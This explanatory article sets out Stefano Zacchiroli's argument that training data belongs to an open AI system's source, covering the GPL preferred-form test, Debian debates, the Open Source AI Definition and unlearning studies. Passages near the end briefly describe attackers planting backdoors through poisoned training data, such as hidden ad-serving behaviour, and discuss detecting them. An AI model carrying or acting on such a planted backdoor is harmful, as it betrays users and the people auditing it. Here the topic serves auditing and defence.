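# Stefano Zacchiroli's argument that training data is part of an open AI system's source

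## Source code, software freedom and the Open Source AI Definition

Open source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, so that anyone who receives a program can read and change it. This arrangement is hard to apply to machine-learning systems, because their behavior is determined by numbers that a computer works out from a large body of examples, the training data. Stefano Zacchiroli, a professor of computer science at Télécom Paris, argues that the most general way to change such a system is to start from the training data and the software that processed it. He pushed unsuccessfully for a definition of open source AI that would require access to the data.

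Zacchiroli has worked since 2001 on Debian, an operating system that volunteers assemble from free software, and led the project from 2010 to 2013. He also co-founded Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code (interview in Software Heritage, 2025). He is a former director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and later wrote the Open Source AI Definition, which he criticizes.

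Zacchiroli's notion of source comes from the free software movement. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, which established the movement's vocabulary, defines a program as free if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute their changed versions. These are usually shortened to use, study, modify and share. In *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype*, Zacchiroli (2025) reminded his audience that the definition applies to a "program", a limit that matters once a product consists largely of data.

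Studying and modifying a program depend on having its source code. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and most of the names, comments and layout that made the code intelligible are lost. A user who has only the compiled file can run and copy it, but changing it means working backwards from the instructions, so permission to modify is of little use without the source code. OSI gives much the same reason in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which says that programs evolve only if people modify them, so modification has to be easy.

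### The preferred form for making modifications

A rule that requires distributors to provide source code must define it, or they could comply by handing over scrambled text. Section 3 of version 2 of *The GNU General Public License* (GPL), from June 1991, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Under this test, a file in any format is source if someone who wanted to change the work would start from it. If a designer builds an image in layers, the layered file is source but the flattened picture is not, even though both open in the same editor. According to the GNU Project, whatever form a developer changes in order to develop a program is the source of that developer's version.

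OSI uses nearly the same words for open source software. Clause 2 of *The Open Source Definition* (2006) accepts as source only "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", and excludes deliberately obscured code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator. Neither the GPL nor the Open Source Definition specifies which modifications count, or what to do when two people would start from different forms. This rarely causes trouble for ordinary programs, since nearly everyone edits the same files, but most of the disagreement over AI models is about these two questions.

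The phrase "preferred form" does not appear in the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), the part of the Debian Social Contract that the project uses to decide whether a work is free enough for its main archive. Clause 2, in the version that Debian (2022) now publishes, requires a program to include source code and to allow distribution in both source and compiled form, but it does not define source. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines in 1997, later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition, which now includes the sentence about the preferred form.

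Debian's developers argued over the omission in 2006, mainly because of firmware, the software that runs inside hardware devices. In *Proposal: The DFSG do not require source code for data, including firmware*, Langasek (2006) called the GPL wording the most commonly cited definition but found "source" poorly defined for works other than programs. One of his examples was videos whose preferred form may be orders of magnitude larger than the finished file, too large for the servers that mirror Debian's archive. Don Armstrong proposed the opposite, a resolution that read the guidelines as requiring, for all "programmatic works", the form that the developer would actually use for modification. It failed narrowly, with 136 votes for it and 149 for further discussion (Debian, *General Resolution: Position statement clarifying DFSG #2*, 2006).

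Debian applies the GPL's test on the authority of its package reviewers, without having written it into the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). These reviewers, the ftp-masters, check each new package and keep a list of common grounds for rejection, the *Reject FAQ*. In an October 2011 entry, they tell packagers to supply the originals of generated files, such as compressed JavaScript libraries, because the compressed files are not "the preferred form of modification". In a January 2012 entry, they apply the phrase to a build tool that carries part of its code as a compressed block, and conclude that such a package fails the DFSG. A participant in the October 2024 thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* noted that Debian's policy manual cites the list as the project's "current working interpretation" of the guidelines. Mo Zhou proposed excluding AI models that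 come without their training data but withdrew the proposal at the discussion stage, according to Debian's *General Resolution: Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025).

### How training turns data into weights

In his March 2025 talk Zacchiroli divided an AI system into four components, a list that by his own account "simplifies things a lot":

- training data, the examples, which pass through several stages of processing
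- the training pipeline, the code and settings that collect, filter and process the data and run the training
- weights, the numbers that training produces
- inference code, the program that loads the weights and computes an output from a user's input

Zacchiroli classed the training data and the weights as data, and the pipeline and the inference code as mixtures of software and data. None of the four is purely a program as the free software definition uses the term.

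For a language model, training runs roughly as follows. The pipeline removes duplicates and unwanted pages from a collection of text and cuts the rest into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as numbers. The weights start at random values. The training program then feeds in a batch of text, has the model assign a probability to each possible next token, and computes a single number, the loss, that is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, and the program moves every weight a small step that way. In symbols,

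w ← w − η∇L(w),

where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection, and the numbers left at the end are the weights. They depend on every part of the data, but the finished file holds no record of which example moved which weight.

There are therefore two ways to change a model. Fine-tuning runs the same training loop from the existing weights on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. Someone who wants a model to answer in a particular law firm's style needs the weights, suitable training code and the firm's own documents, but not the original data. In retraining, the developer changes the data, code or settings and runs the pipeline again from new random weights. This requires the original data, or whatever part of it the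 developer keeps, and for a large model an enormous amount of computing. In *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a message to a Debian mailing list, Zacchiroli accepted that most changes to big models will start from the weights but insisted that some changes cannot be made that way.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training, and anyone who has the checkpoints and the data can resume training partway through. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) describes a study of this general kind on Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorized or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had released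 the full dataset and the checkpoints along with the final weights.

In the talk *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) compared training data to source code, the neural network to a compiler, and the model to a program. OSI rejects this comparison in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, maintaining that training data "does not equate to a software source code" because practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. Both positions define source as the preferred form for making modifications, but they disagree about which form people who modify models prefer.

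### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) took up the question in 2022. Clause 2 of its older definition described source code as the preferred form for changing a program, but OSI says "nobody had a clear answer" to what that form would be for an AI system. OSI's timeline begins in July 2022 with a podcast series in which Mo Zhou explained why Debian would not distribute AI models any time soon. The first meeting on the definition took place in San Francisco in June 2023, and town halls ran from January to October 2024. Zacchiroli describes a "co-design process" of about two years with activists, academics, civil society and industry, while the news site FOSS Force counts about two years of research and collaboration, of which the design process took one. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025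 and AI_dev* (2025). OSI's board approved the definition in October 2024.

Participants in that process discussed the relation between weights and data more than anything else. Volunteer groups studied which components people need to modify a system. They rated the code for training and data processing above access to the data itself, according to the Open Source Initiative, and that finding shaped the definition's text.

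Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) grants the four freedoms for AI systems and makes access to the "preferred form" a precondition for exercising them. The Open Source Initiative then lists what that form must include for machine learning, under the headings of code, parameters and data information. Arranged by Zacchiroli's four components, the requirements are these:

| Component | What OSAID 1.0 requires |
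|---|---|
| Training data | Data information: a detailed description of the data and lists of obtainable sources, under OSI-approved terms |
| Training pipeline | The complete code for processing and filtering the data and for training, with the settings used, under OSI-approved licenses |
| Weights | The weights and other parameters, under OSI-approved terms; checkpoints are an example of what this might include |
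| Inference code | The complete code for running the system, including the model architecture, under OSI-approved licenses |

The Open Source AI Definition accepts a description in place of the component itself only for training data. The description must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot lawfully be shared, and explain where it came from, what it covers, and how it was obtained, selected, labeled and filtered. The developer must also list the publicly available data, with where to find it, and the data that third parties supply, including for a fee. OSI wanted the definition to cover fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the records used to train a model.

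The Open Source Initiative's explanations do not all match this text. In its answers to common questions, it states that open data, meaning data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare, "must be shared", and it counts all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form. The 2025 report similarly allows detailed information to replace the data only "when distribution isn't possible". But the article of September 2026 simply lets developers choose between providing the training data and providing a detailed account of it. The clause in version 1.0 requires descriptions and lists, but does not require developers to release any dataset, even a shareable one. Zacchiroli's criticism starts from the fact that, even on the stricter reading, a system can qualify when part of its data is closed to outsiders.

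During the validation phase, volunteers checked existing models against the draft. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or came with restrictive legal terms.

### Zacchiroli's part in the drafting

Zacchiroli has disclosed that he took part in the process "as an independent academic". The Open Source Initiative lists him among the participants in a workshop on training data in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024, weeks before the release. On 29 October he wrote to a Debian mailing list that he had "fought (and lost)" to make access to training data mandatory. Carter (2024) quotes the message in a reply, *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*.

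Zacchiroli made that remark while defending OSI. Jonathan Carter, a fellow Debian developer, had suggested that OSI designed the definition to let restrictive corporate licenses through. Zacchiroli answered that Meta would have to change the license of its Llama models, list the publicly available training data and release its whole training pipeline to comply with the definition. He doubted that Meta would ever do this, but thought that if it did, the outcome would be good for the world, though "not *as good*" as access to the entire dataset. Carter was unpersuaded and replied that the new definition lacked the old one's explicit guarantee of free redistribution.

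The clause Zacchiroli unsuccessfully opposed is still in force. OSI's roadmap included an updated definition by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Joomla Community Magazine. On 21 October 2026, OSI held the first of a series of meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the meetings as discussions of the definition's future. When OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December, its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

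## Why retraining makes the data part of the source

Zacchiroli gave the fullest account of his reasons in his message of 15 May 2025 to a Debian mailing list. He was answering Aigars Mahinovs, a fellow Debian developer, who found it hard to believe that anyone would dig through gigabytes of text when they could adjust the script that collects it. Zacchiroli sympathized but thought Mahinovs was pushing the point too far. His argument has four premises:

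1. Some changes to a trained model can start from the weights.
2. For big models, most changes will start there, whether one counts the uses or the people who make them.
3. Only someone with the full training dataset and pipeline has the "most general" way of changing a model, because some changes cannot start from the weights at all.
4. Most organizations, including Debian, lack the resources to retrain a big model, but having the data is still not equivalent to lacking it.

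He concluded that having the data is better than not having it, and that Debian should debate how much to require for its main archive. He did not call the data part of the source in that message, but he had done so in passing on 7 February 2025, when he wrote that the preferred form of a completely free language model "includes the dataset". To get from the four premises to that statement, he needs a fifth premise that he did not argue for in either message, which is that the preferred form has to allow the most general changes and not just the most common ones.

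### What a retrainer can do that a fine-tuner cannot

Zacchiroli did not put the argument in symbols, but a simple notation makes the third premise precise. Training is a function

w = T(D, C, s),

where w stands for the weights, D for the training data, C for the code and settings, and s for the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. A fine-tuner has w and can compute F(w, E), where F is a further run of training and E a set of new examples. A retrainer has w, D, C and s. That person can also compute F(w, E), and can compute T(D′, C′, s′) for any change to the data, code or seed. Retraining is more general in the sense that the retrainer can do everything the fine-tuner can do and more.

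A fine-tuner can change a model's weights to any values, including the ones retraining would have produced, but does not know which values those are. Compiled programs pose the same problem. A participant in the forum thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, on OSI's website, compared a model released without its data to a binary file that users are free to edit byte by byte.

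A spam filter with a single weight shows what is missing. The filter marks a message as spam if it contains more than w links. Training sets w halfway between the average number of links in legitimate messages and the average in spam. Suppose somebody wrongly labeled two newsletters as spam, and a user wants the filter that training would have produced without them. Two different datasets could lie behind the same filter:

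| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | average of 2 links | average of 2 links |
| Real spam | 2 messages, average of 10 links | 6 messages, average of 8 links |
| Mislabeled newsletters | 2 messages, 4 links each | 2 messages, 4 links each |
| Average for everything labeled spam | 7 | 7 |
| Trained weight w | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Weight after retraining without the newsletters | 6 | 5 |

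A fine-tuner who has only the weight and the two newsletters cannot tell whether the corrected weight is 5 or 6, which determines how the filter treats a message with six links. Further training on the correctly labeled newsletters would push the weight up, but nothing in the file shows where to stop. A retrainer with all the training data can find the corrected weight by deleting the two examples and running the program again. For this filter, the number of messages labeled spam and their average number of links could replace the data, but nobody knows of a similarly short summary for a neural network with billions of weights.

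### Experiments on removing data

Researchers call this task machine unlearning. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) defines the aim as updating a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the removed data. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. In another OSI forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant argued that studies had already shown unlearning to work without the original data, so developers need not share it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, which Zacchiroli did not cite, only partly support that argument.

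O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, directly compared retraining with fine-tuning. They wanted language models that lacked certain biology knowledge that could help someone develop weapons. To retrain, they filtered the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used late in training. To fine-tune, they applied circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that unwanted text triggers, to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

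Circuit breaking and data filtering did about equally well on ordinary tests. Circuit breaking suppressed slightly more of the targeted knowledge on multiple-choice questions, and filtering suppressed slightly more when the model had to judge each answer separately. Neither did much harm to general knowledge. But the effect of filtering lasted longer. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained the targeted knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the filtered topics, over ten times as much as the models that relied on fine-tuning methods alone.

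Circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas retraining produced a model that had never acquired it. This supports Zacchiroli's claim that some changes cannot be made starting from the weights, at least with the methods that O'Brien and colleagues tried on one subject and one size of model. A better method might match retraining. Circuit breaking also had an advantage over filtering, because it made it harder for a model to use the unwanted information when it appeared in a prompt, which the filtered models could still do. Controlling the data did not guarantee the intended result either. When the researchers added deliberately false biology documents late in training, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

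An unlearned model can also differ from a retrained one in ways that its scores don't show. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested models that process both images and text. Of the unlearned models they classed as healthy, 78% moved closer to the retrained model in their scores, but 94% moved farther from it in their internal activity. In one test, the unlearned models still answered 25% of the science questions they should have forgotten, compared with 6% for the retrained model. This evidence is less direct than that in *Deep Ignorance* because the researchers produced the comparison model with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, instead of repeating all of the training.

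Tests of unlearning can make it look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give a model so much new information that they may reteach it what it had forgotten. This objection has little force against the Wikipedia experiment, because that text was unrelated to biology and the filtered models gained nothing from it. A fine-tuner often cannot check whether unlearning worked by comparing the model with a retrained one either. According to *BLUR* (2025), that comparison is the "gold standard" but is usually impractical for large language models because of the cost, and sometimes because researchers lack access to the original dataset.

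### How people change open models

Two studies of Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, support Zacchiroli's concession that most changes start from the weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) analyzed the repository when it held over 1.5 million models and found that most generative models there rely on adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights alone. Many people find even fine-tuning difficult, so they are unlikely to retrain a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined Hugging Face discussions and found that users asked for help with the process in about a fifth of the threads related to fine-tuning. The discussions clustered around smaller models, which need less hardware.

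Users also disagree about whether they need the data. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers. One group wanted code, data and weights, so that others could rebuild a model from scratch. Another group, the "pragmatists", welcomed any release they found useful, including weights alone.

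These studies record what people do with the models that developers release, and developers very rarely release complete training datasets, as Zacchiroli noted in his March 2025 talk. Users who have only the weights must start every change from them, whatever they would have preferred. The studies are therefore much better evidence of how often people start from the weights than of whether they prefer to.

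Outsiders mostly fine-tune existing models, but the developers retrain them to make new versions. In the OSI forum thread *Training data access*, a participant observed that each new version of the big models that strive to be open is completely retrained, with changes to the dataset, the pipeline and the model architecture. Stefano Maffulli of OSI, who opposed a data requirement, partly agreed. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, he wrote that nobody rebuilds models like OLMo or Pythia just to replicate them. But he accepted that people retrain from scratch to improve on existing systems, and he could see a case for doing so to fix bugs and security flaws.

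### From "most general" to "preferred"

The step from "most general" to "preferred" is the weakest in the argument. An ordinary program's source code allows more changes than the compiled file and is also easier to edit. For a large model, the data allows more changes, but most changes are cheaper to make from the weights, and it is unclear under the GPL's test which advantage counts. Generality cannot be enough on its own, since the most general way to change a photograph is to retake it, but nobody regards the scene as the photograph's source. A developer can copy and hand over a dataset, unlike a scene, so it is more reasonable to ask for, but users may still prefer to work from the weights.

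Zacchiroli recognized this difficulty, and suggested in the same debate that machine-learning models might be the first case of one artifact with several "source codes", which different users prefer for different purposes, such as fine-tuning and retraining. He added that "source code" in the DFSG need not mean the preferred form for modification, though he was attached to that stronger notion. He also mentioned people who "are fine with the limited modifications" they can make without the data (Zacchiroli, 2025).

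The Debian developer Sam Hartman argued in *Proposal Alternative* (2025) that the weights are often the preferred form because of the cost of training. He said people would not choose to start from the original data even if they had it. He compared fine-tuning all of a model's weights to programming in Smalltalk, where developers change a running system and save the result. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a message in the same debate, gives the example of the spam filter rspamd. The message's author trains the filter on incoming mail, does not keep every message, and changes the filter by training it on more mail. The author would distribute the weights along with whatever messages and scripts remained.

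The rspamd example is convincing because even the author has nothing better to offer. Developers who keep their dataset and reuse it for the next version do have something better, and Hartman's own draft resolution may not accept their model without it. Under the draft, a form is not the preferred one if "upstream", the developers whose software Debian packages, has a more preferred form that is not public. If upstream means the company that trained a language model and still works from its dataset, the draft requires the data. If it means the author of an application who fine-tuned someone else's model, that model and the fine-tuning data are enough.

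Hartman had described Debian's practice in similar terms in February 2025, writing that the project looks at what upstream and the packagers do when they modify a package. He was answering Sam Johnston, who argued that some practitioners will use the data, so it must be included to protect their freedom.

Developers' practice supports Zacchiroli's conclusion better than the premise that the preferred form must allow the most general changes. A participant in *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* argued that no definition of the preferred form can exclude anything that AI builders prefer to use when they modify their own systems. Builders repeatedly filter, deduplicate and normalize their data while developing a single model, so the data qualifies as part of the preferred form. This argument does not need the premise about general changes. Its difficulty is that a model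 retrained from new random weights keeps none of the old ones. Maffulli described such retraining as building a new system, and on that view it does not modify the old one.

### Whether the pipeline is the source

The first of Mahinovs's two objections to treating the data as the preferred form was the computing power needed to use it. On 14 May, he asked whether training data would still qualify if using it took 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors running for a month. He argued that a form almost nobody can use cannot be the preferred one. Zacchiroli's fourth premise is a reply to this, but it establishes only that the data has value to those who can use it. The objection is much weaker for smaller models. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the main organizations behind *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

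Mahinovs also objected that people who want to change the data edit the pipeline that gathers it. On 15 May, he called the pipeline the actual source code and the raw training data "an intermediate build artifact". Editing the data by hand would be like editing the output of Bison, a tool that writes part of a program from a grammar, instead of the grammar itself. Mahinovs would accept a pipeline that downloads a snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, even though the snapshot in his example expands to 468 tebibytes and Debian could not redistribute it.

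Developers may well prefer to change a filter rather than individual documents, but a download script is only partly comparable to a Bison grammar. The grammar contains everything specific to the code that Bison generates from it, while the script does not contain the web pages, so someone who has only the collecting code cannot rebuild the dataset. Mahinovs allowed for this by assuming that others can rerun the pipeline and that the raw material is generally available. Zacchiroli agreed that where the data is hosted matters less than whether users can get the full dataset somewhere, but he warned that an outside host might lose or delete it.

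### Whether the data is a separate asset

Others deny that training data is a form of the model. In *Training data access*, a participant argued that the mathematical operations in a model are exactly defined even if no one knows the training data, and that the data rarely explains the model's decisions. On this view, the data is a separate asset, useful like documentation, and developers should publish it when they can, but a model can be open source without it. A post in the same thread adds that the author of almost any program can choose to make it open source. A data requirement would take that choice away from developers who cannot lawfully share their data.

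A participant replied that if training data is part of the preferred form, the definition must include it. Otherwise, an open source model would resemble a compiled program with an open license and no source code. In 2026, the French consultancy inno3 similarly called the weights of a model built into free software "functionally equivalent to object code", the output of a compiler.

The comparison with documentation fails on one point, because documentation is not an input to T. A developer can rewrite all of it without affecting the weights, but removing documents from the training data changes them. The separate-asset view is stronger on control. A programmer who edits a line of source code can usually predict the effect, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did not get the effect they wanted from the false documents they wrote. The point about developers who cannot share their data is relevant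 to what a definition should require, but not to which form people prefer for making changes.

In *Training data access*, the lawyer Richard Fontana argued that the preferred-form requirement has always had practical limits. He cited the system library exemption in version 2 of the GPL, which lets distributors leave out the source of components that normally come with the operating system. Historically, developers could not obtain free source code for parts of proprietary operating systems, and in general they cannot provide the training data of large language models on free terms either. He added that he would not overstate the analogy.

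An unnamed participant in the archived thread answered that training data is the opposite of a system library. The exception is based on the assumption that every user's system already has the library, and that one library can replace another with no practical effect. Only the developer has the training data, and nobody can swap in a different dataset and expect similar results.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) later defended its definition with much the same comparison as Fontana's. Its *How we passed the AI conundrums* describes a hypothetical text editor for Mac OS whose author cannot share Apple's libraries. Volunteers take the code that the author can share, remove the dependencies and adapt the editor to run on GNU. This works because other libraries can do the same job, but a substitute dataset would produce a different model, and without the original nobody could measure how different.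 The analogy also supports part of Zacchiroli's case, because an exception is necessary only for something that the rule would otherwise cover. Fontana himself wrote that the preferred form arguably includes the code that the GPL exempts.

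## What a description of the data leaves out

Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition allows a developer to comply without releasing any training data. Recipients get the weights, the complete pipeline and information about the data, but they can retrain the model only if they can gather the data themselves. How much of it they can gather depends on whether it is private, public or for sale.

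The definition requires a complete description of all the data, including records that nobody may share. The description is most useful alongside the pipeline, because a recipient can then read how the developer selected and labeled the examples, change a rule such as one that discards short documents, and run the altered pipeline on other data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives the example of a hospital that builds a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital gets a working model, but it cannot check whether the original developer mislabeled a particular scan, or retrain the original model with that scan removed.

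In the thread *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, Zacchiroli wrote that activists can rewrite non-free code if they have enough programmers, but sometimes nobody can recreate non-open data and release it under a free license, whatever their resources. He was explaining why he judges non-open data less harshly than non-free code, but the same fact limits what anyone can do with a description of the data. The requirement to describe the data also does not oblige developers to keep it. Developers who delete it after training can still describe it in full, but they can no longer retrain the model themselves. Russ Allbery was wary of making exceptions for people who delete their data on purpose, and Zacchiroli agreed.

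For publicly available data, the developer must list the datasets and where to find them. This can be as good as receiving the data, provided the online copy is still the one the developer used. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, gave examples where it is not. In a forum discussion summarized in OSI's *Open Source AI Definition – Weekly update June 10*, he mentioned Pythia-Chat-Base-7, a chat model whose dataset had stale links and no version numbers. In a later talk, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, he explained that, because of copyright, open image datasets usually consist of web addresses and a download script, so each download may produce a slightly different dataset.

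The developer must also list data that third parties supply, even if they charge for it. A buyer who obtains the same version can retrain the model just as the developer could. But the definition doesn't limit the price, and the seller may forbid the buyer to share the data. Everyone who receives the buyer's modified model then has to pay for the data themselves. OSI compares such data to a component that builders of open hardware have to buy.

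OSI argues that these requirements let outsiders build on a system with the same information its developers used. A participant in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* called this inconsistent, because the developers used the data itself.

### Who can test for a "substantially equivalent system"

The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". An earlier draft, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) defended in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, added that this person could use "the same or similar data". OSI's example was a model trained on text licensed from Reddit. If another developer could build an equivalent model with Reddit text from Common Crawl, the original would qualify. Version 1.0 omits the phrase about similar data and does not define how close the two systems must be or how to compare them.

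The Open Source AI Definition also doesn't appoint anyone to compare a rebuilt system with the original. The Open Source Initiative reviews legal documents and has ruled out reviewing individual AI systems. According to its *Open Source AI Definition – Weekly update June 24*, a forum participant asked in June 2024 how anyone could assess data information without recreating the system. Another proposed controlled experiments, and Maffulli replied that students at CMU would test whether a description was enough to recreate a model faithfully. For a large model, only an organization with a great deal of computing power could run such a test. If the new model turned out worse, the testers would not know whether the cause was the description, the substitute data or their own work.

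Even a successful rebuild would not give recipients everything they could do with the data. If the developer of the spam filter used dataset A and a skilled person reconstructed dataset B from the description, the two filters would be identical, which is more than the definition asks. But they would differ once someone removed the mislabeled newsletters and retrained. If D is the original data, D̂ the substitute and x the examples to remove, then, with the same code and settings,

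T(D) = T(D̂) does not imply T(D − x) = T(D̂ − x).

Two systems can therefore behave identically today but respond differently to the same correction. This argument is a reconstruction on Zacchiroli's behalf, and it applies only to changes that involve the original examples. Fine-tuning the filter on new mail, for instance, doesn't require them.

Having the original data does not guarantee an identical model either. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists other influences on the weights, including software versions, processor type and the order in which parallel computations finish. But recipients with the data can retrain the model several times, measure how much the results vary by chance, and check whether the released model falls within that range.

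### Studying a model through its data

Zacchiroli wrote much less about the freedom to study than about the freedom to modify, so most of the argument here comes from others. A participant in the 2025 Debian thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* argued that source code should let people audit the software and see how its makers built it, as well as change it. The participant wrote that weights are enough for some modifications, but that nobody can learn from them how the developers chose to label the data.

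Training data can show what a model had the chance to learn. If a model scores well on a published exam, a researcher with the data can search it for the exam questions, while a researcher with only a description has to trust that the developer looked for them. In *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*, Di Cosmo (2026) lists this problem among the consequences of undisclosed data. He adds that authors cannot find out whether a model was trained on their work. Di Cosmo directs Software Heritage, the archive he and Zacchiroli founded. Pappacoda quotes an anecdote in which a model identified an unknown biomarker for cancer, and researchers could verify the finding only because they had the dataset. The anecdote does not identify the model or the study.

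Bias is a harder case, because a good description may be more useful than the raw data. Nobody can read billions of documents, but a page on who labeled the examples, and by what rules, may explain a skewed result. Sam Hartman similarly suggested in OSI's forum that data information could help people understand a model better than the raw data would. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, considered the full dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for open source AI and put more weight on the code that processes it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition – Weekly update september 16*. Jean-Pierre Lorré, who took part in drafting the definition, at first thought the data indispensable. In OSI's *Jean-Pierre Lorre*, he said he had come to think the description was enough for the freedom to study.

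A description can include only the biases its author knows about. If the labelers consistently misread one dialect and nobody noticed, the description will state their rules accurately but omit the error. Someone with the data could sample the labels and find it. The processing code would not reveal the error, because it contains the filtering rules but not the examples that passed them.

The data matters most when the developer has something to hide. The person who opened the Debian thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) described a model that starts to deliver advertisements. With ordinary free software, a user can delete the pop-up's code and recompile the program. Without the training data, the person argued, only the original developer can find the cause and produce a clean model. The participant in the 2025 thread was more cautious. Attackers who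 control a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that certain prompts trigger. Finding one is difficult even with the data, but the data makes the search possible, and for smaller models people could remove the planted examples and retrain. Without the data, they would have to reverse engineer the weights, which the participant considered far harder.

Inspecting data works best when the planted examples share something an investigator can look for. A search for a company's name would find a thousand flattering reviews of its products, but not examples that look ordinary individually and have an effect only in combination. Data information helps little in either case, because a developer who planted the examples would be unlikely to describe them.

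### The comparison with XZ Utils

Zacchiroli's own remark about hidden behavior concerns XZ Utils, a data compression tool that many Linux systems use. In 2024 programmers discovered a backdoor in it. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) recounts that several accounts had pressured the original maintainer into giving a contributor called JiaT75 control of the project. Part of the malicious code was in the archives that the project released but not in its public repository, according to a message that Jeff (2024) quotes on a security mailing list. People who read the code in the repository therefore did not see all the code that distributors compiled.

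Zacchiroli (February 2025) asked in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* whether Debian should ship models it cannot rebuild, even if they "allegedly" come with all their data and pipeline under free licenses. Shipping such models reminded him of the XZ Utils hack, and he thought it would be unwise never to retrain a model that Debian had the resources to retrain.

Zacchiroli had in mind models whose developers do publish their data. He worried that the published data might not be what produced the weights. Publishing the data does not settle this, so somebody has to retrain the model and compare the results. His point supports a data requirement only indirectly, because nobody can make that check from data information alone, however much computing power they have.

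The check is also weaker for models than for programs. Anyone can compare the XZ Utils archive with the repository byte by byte, and an unexplained difference is grounds for suspicion. Zacchiroli noted that retraining usually won't reproduce a model bit for bit, so even an honest developer's weights will usually differ from the rebuilt ones. A backdoor that affects a handful of prompts could go unnoticed among those differences. Hatta considers exact reproduction difficult but possible, and cites researchers who achieved it for seven deep-learning models by controlling the sources of randomness. For large language models, the cost of retraining remains an obstacle.

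### OSI's reasons for not requiring all the data

In *OSAID requires the training data*, Maffulli (2025) wrote on 14 February 2025 that it is "a common misunderstanding" that the definition leaves the data out. He argued that requiring both detailed information about the data and the complete processing code amounts to requiring the data. He conceded that the text could have been clearer and promised to fix it in later versions.

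OSI had not always taken this view. Its *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* described training data as a benefit, not a requirement. A little over a month later, its *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments* announced new wording that "clarifies that all the training data needs to be shared and disclosed". The two sentences Maffulli quoted do not support his reading, since one requires information about the data and the other requires code. His promised correction would matter a great deal, but OSI has not yet replaced version 1.0.

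In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative divides training data into four classes according to the legal constraints on it:

| Class of data | What others may do with it | What OSI asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, preserve, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays online | Disclose it and where to get it |
| Obtainable | Acquire it, possibly for a fee | Disclose it and where to get it |
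| Unshareable | Nothing, for example because it identifies patients | Describe it in detail |

The distinctions exist mainly because permission to train on data often does not include permission to redistribute it. Copyright exceptions for training differ between countries, and privacy law gives patients control over their records. Other mechanisms protect much Indigenous knowledge. Some data is in the public domain in one country and not in another, so a developer may feel safe using it but be unable to promise recipients abroad that they can safely use it too.

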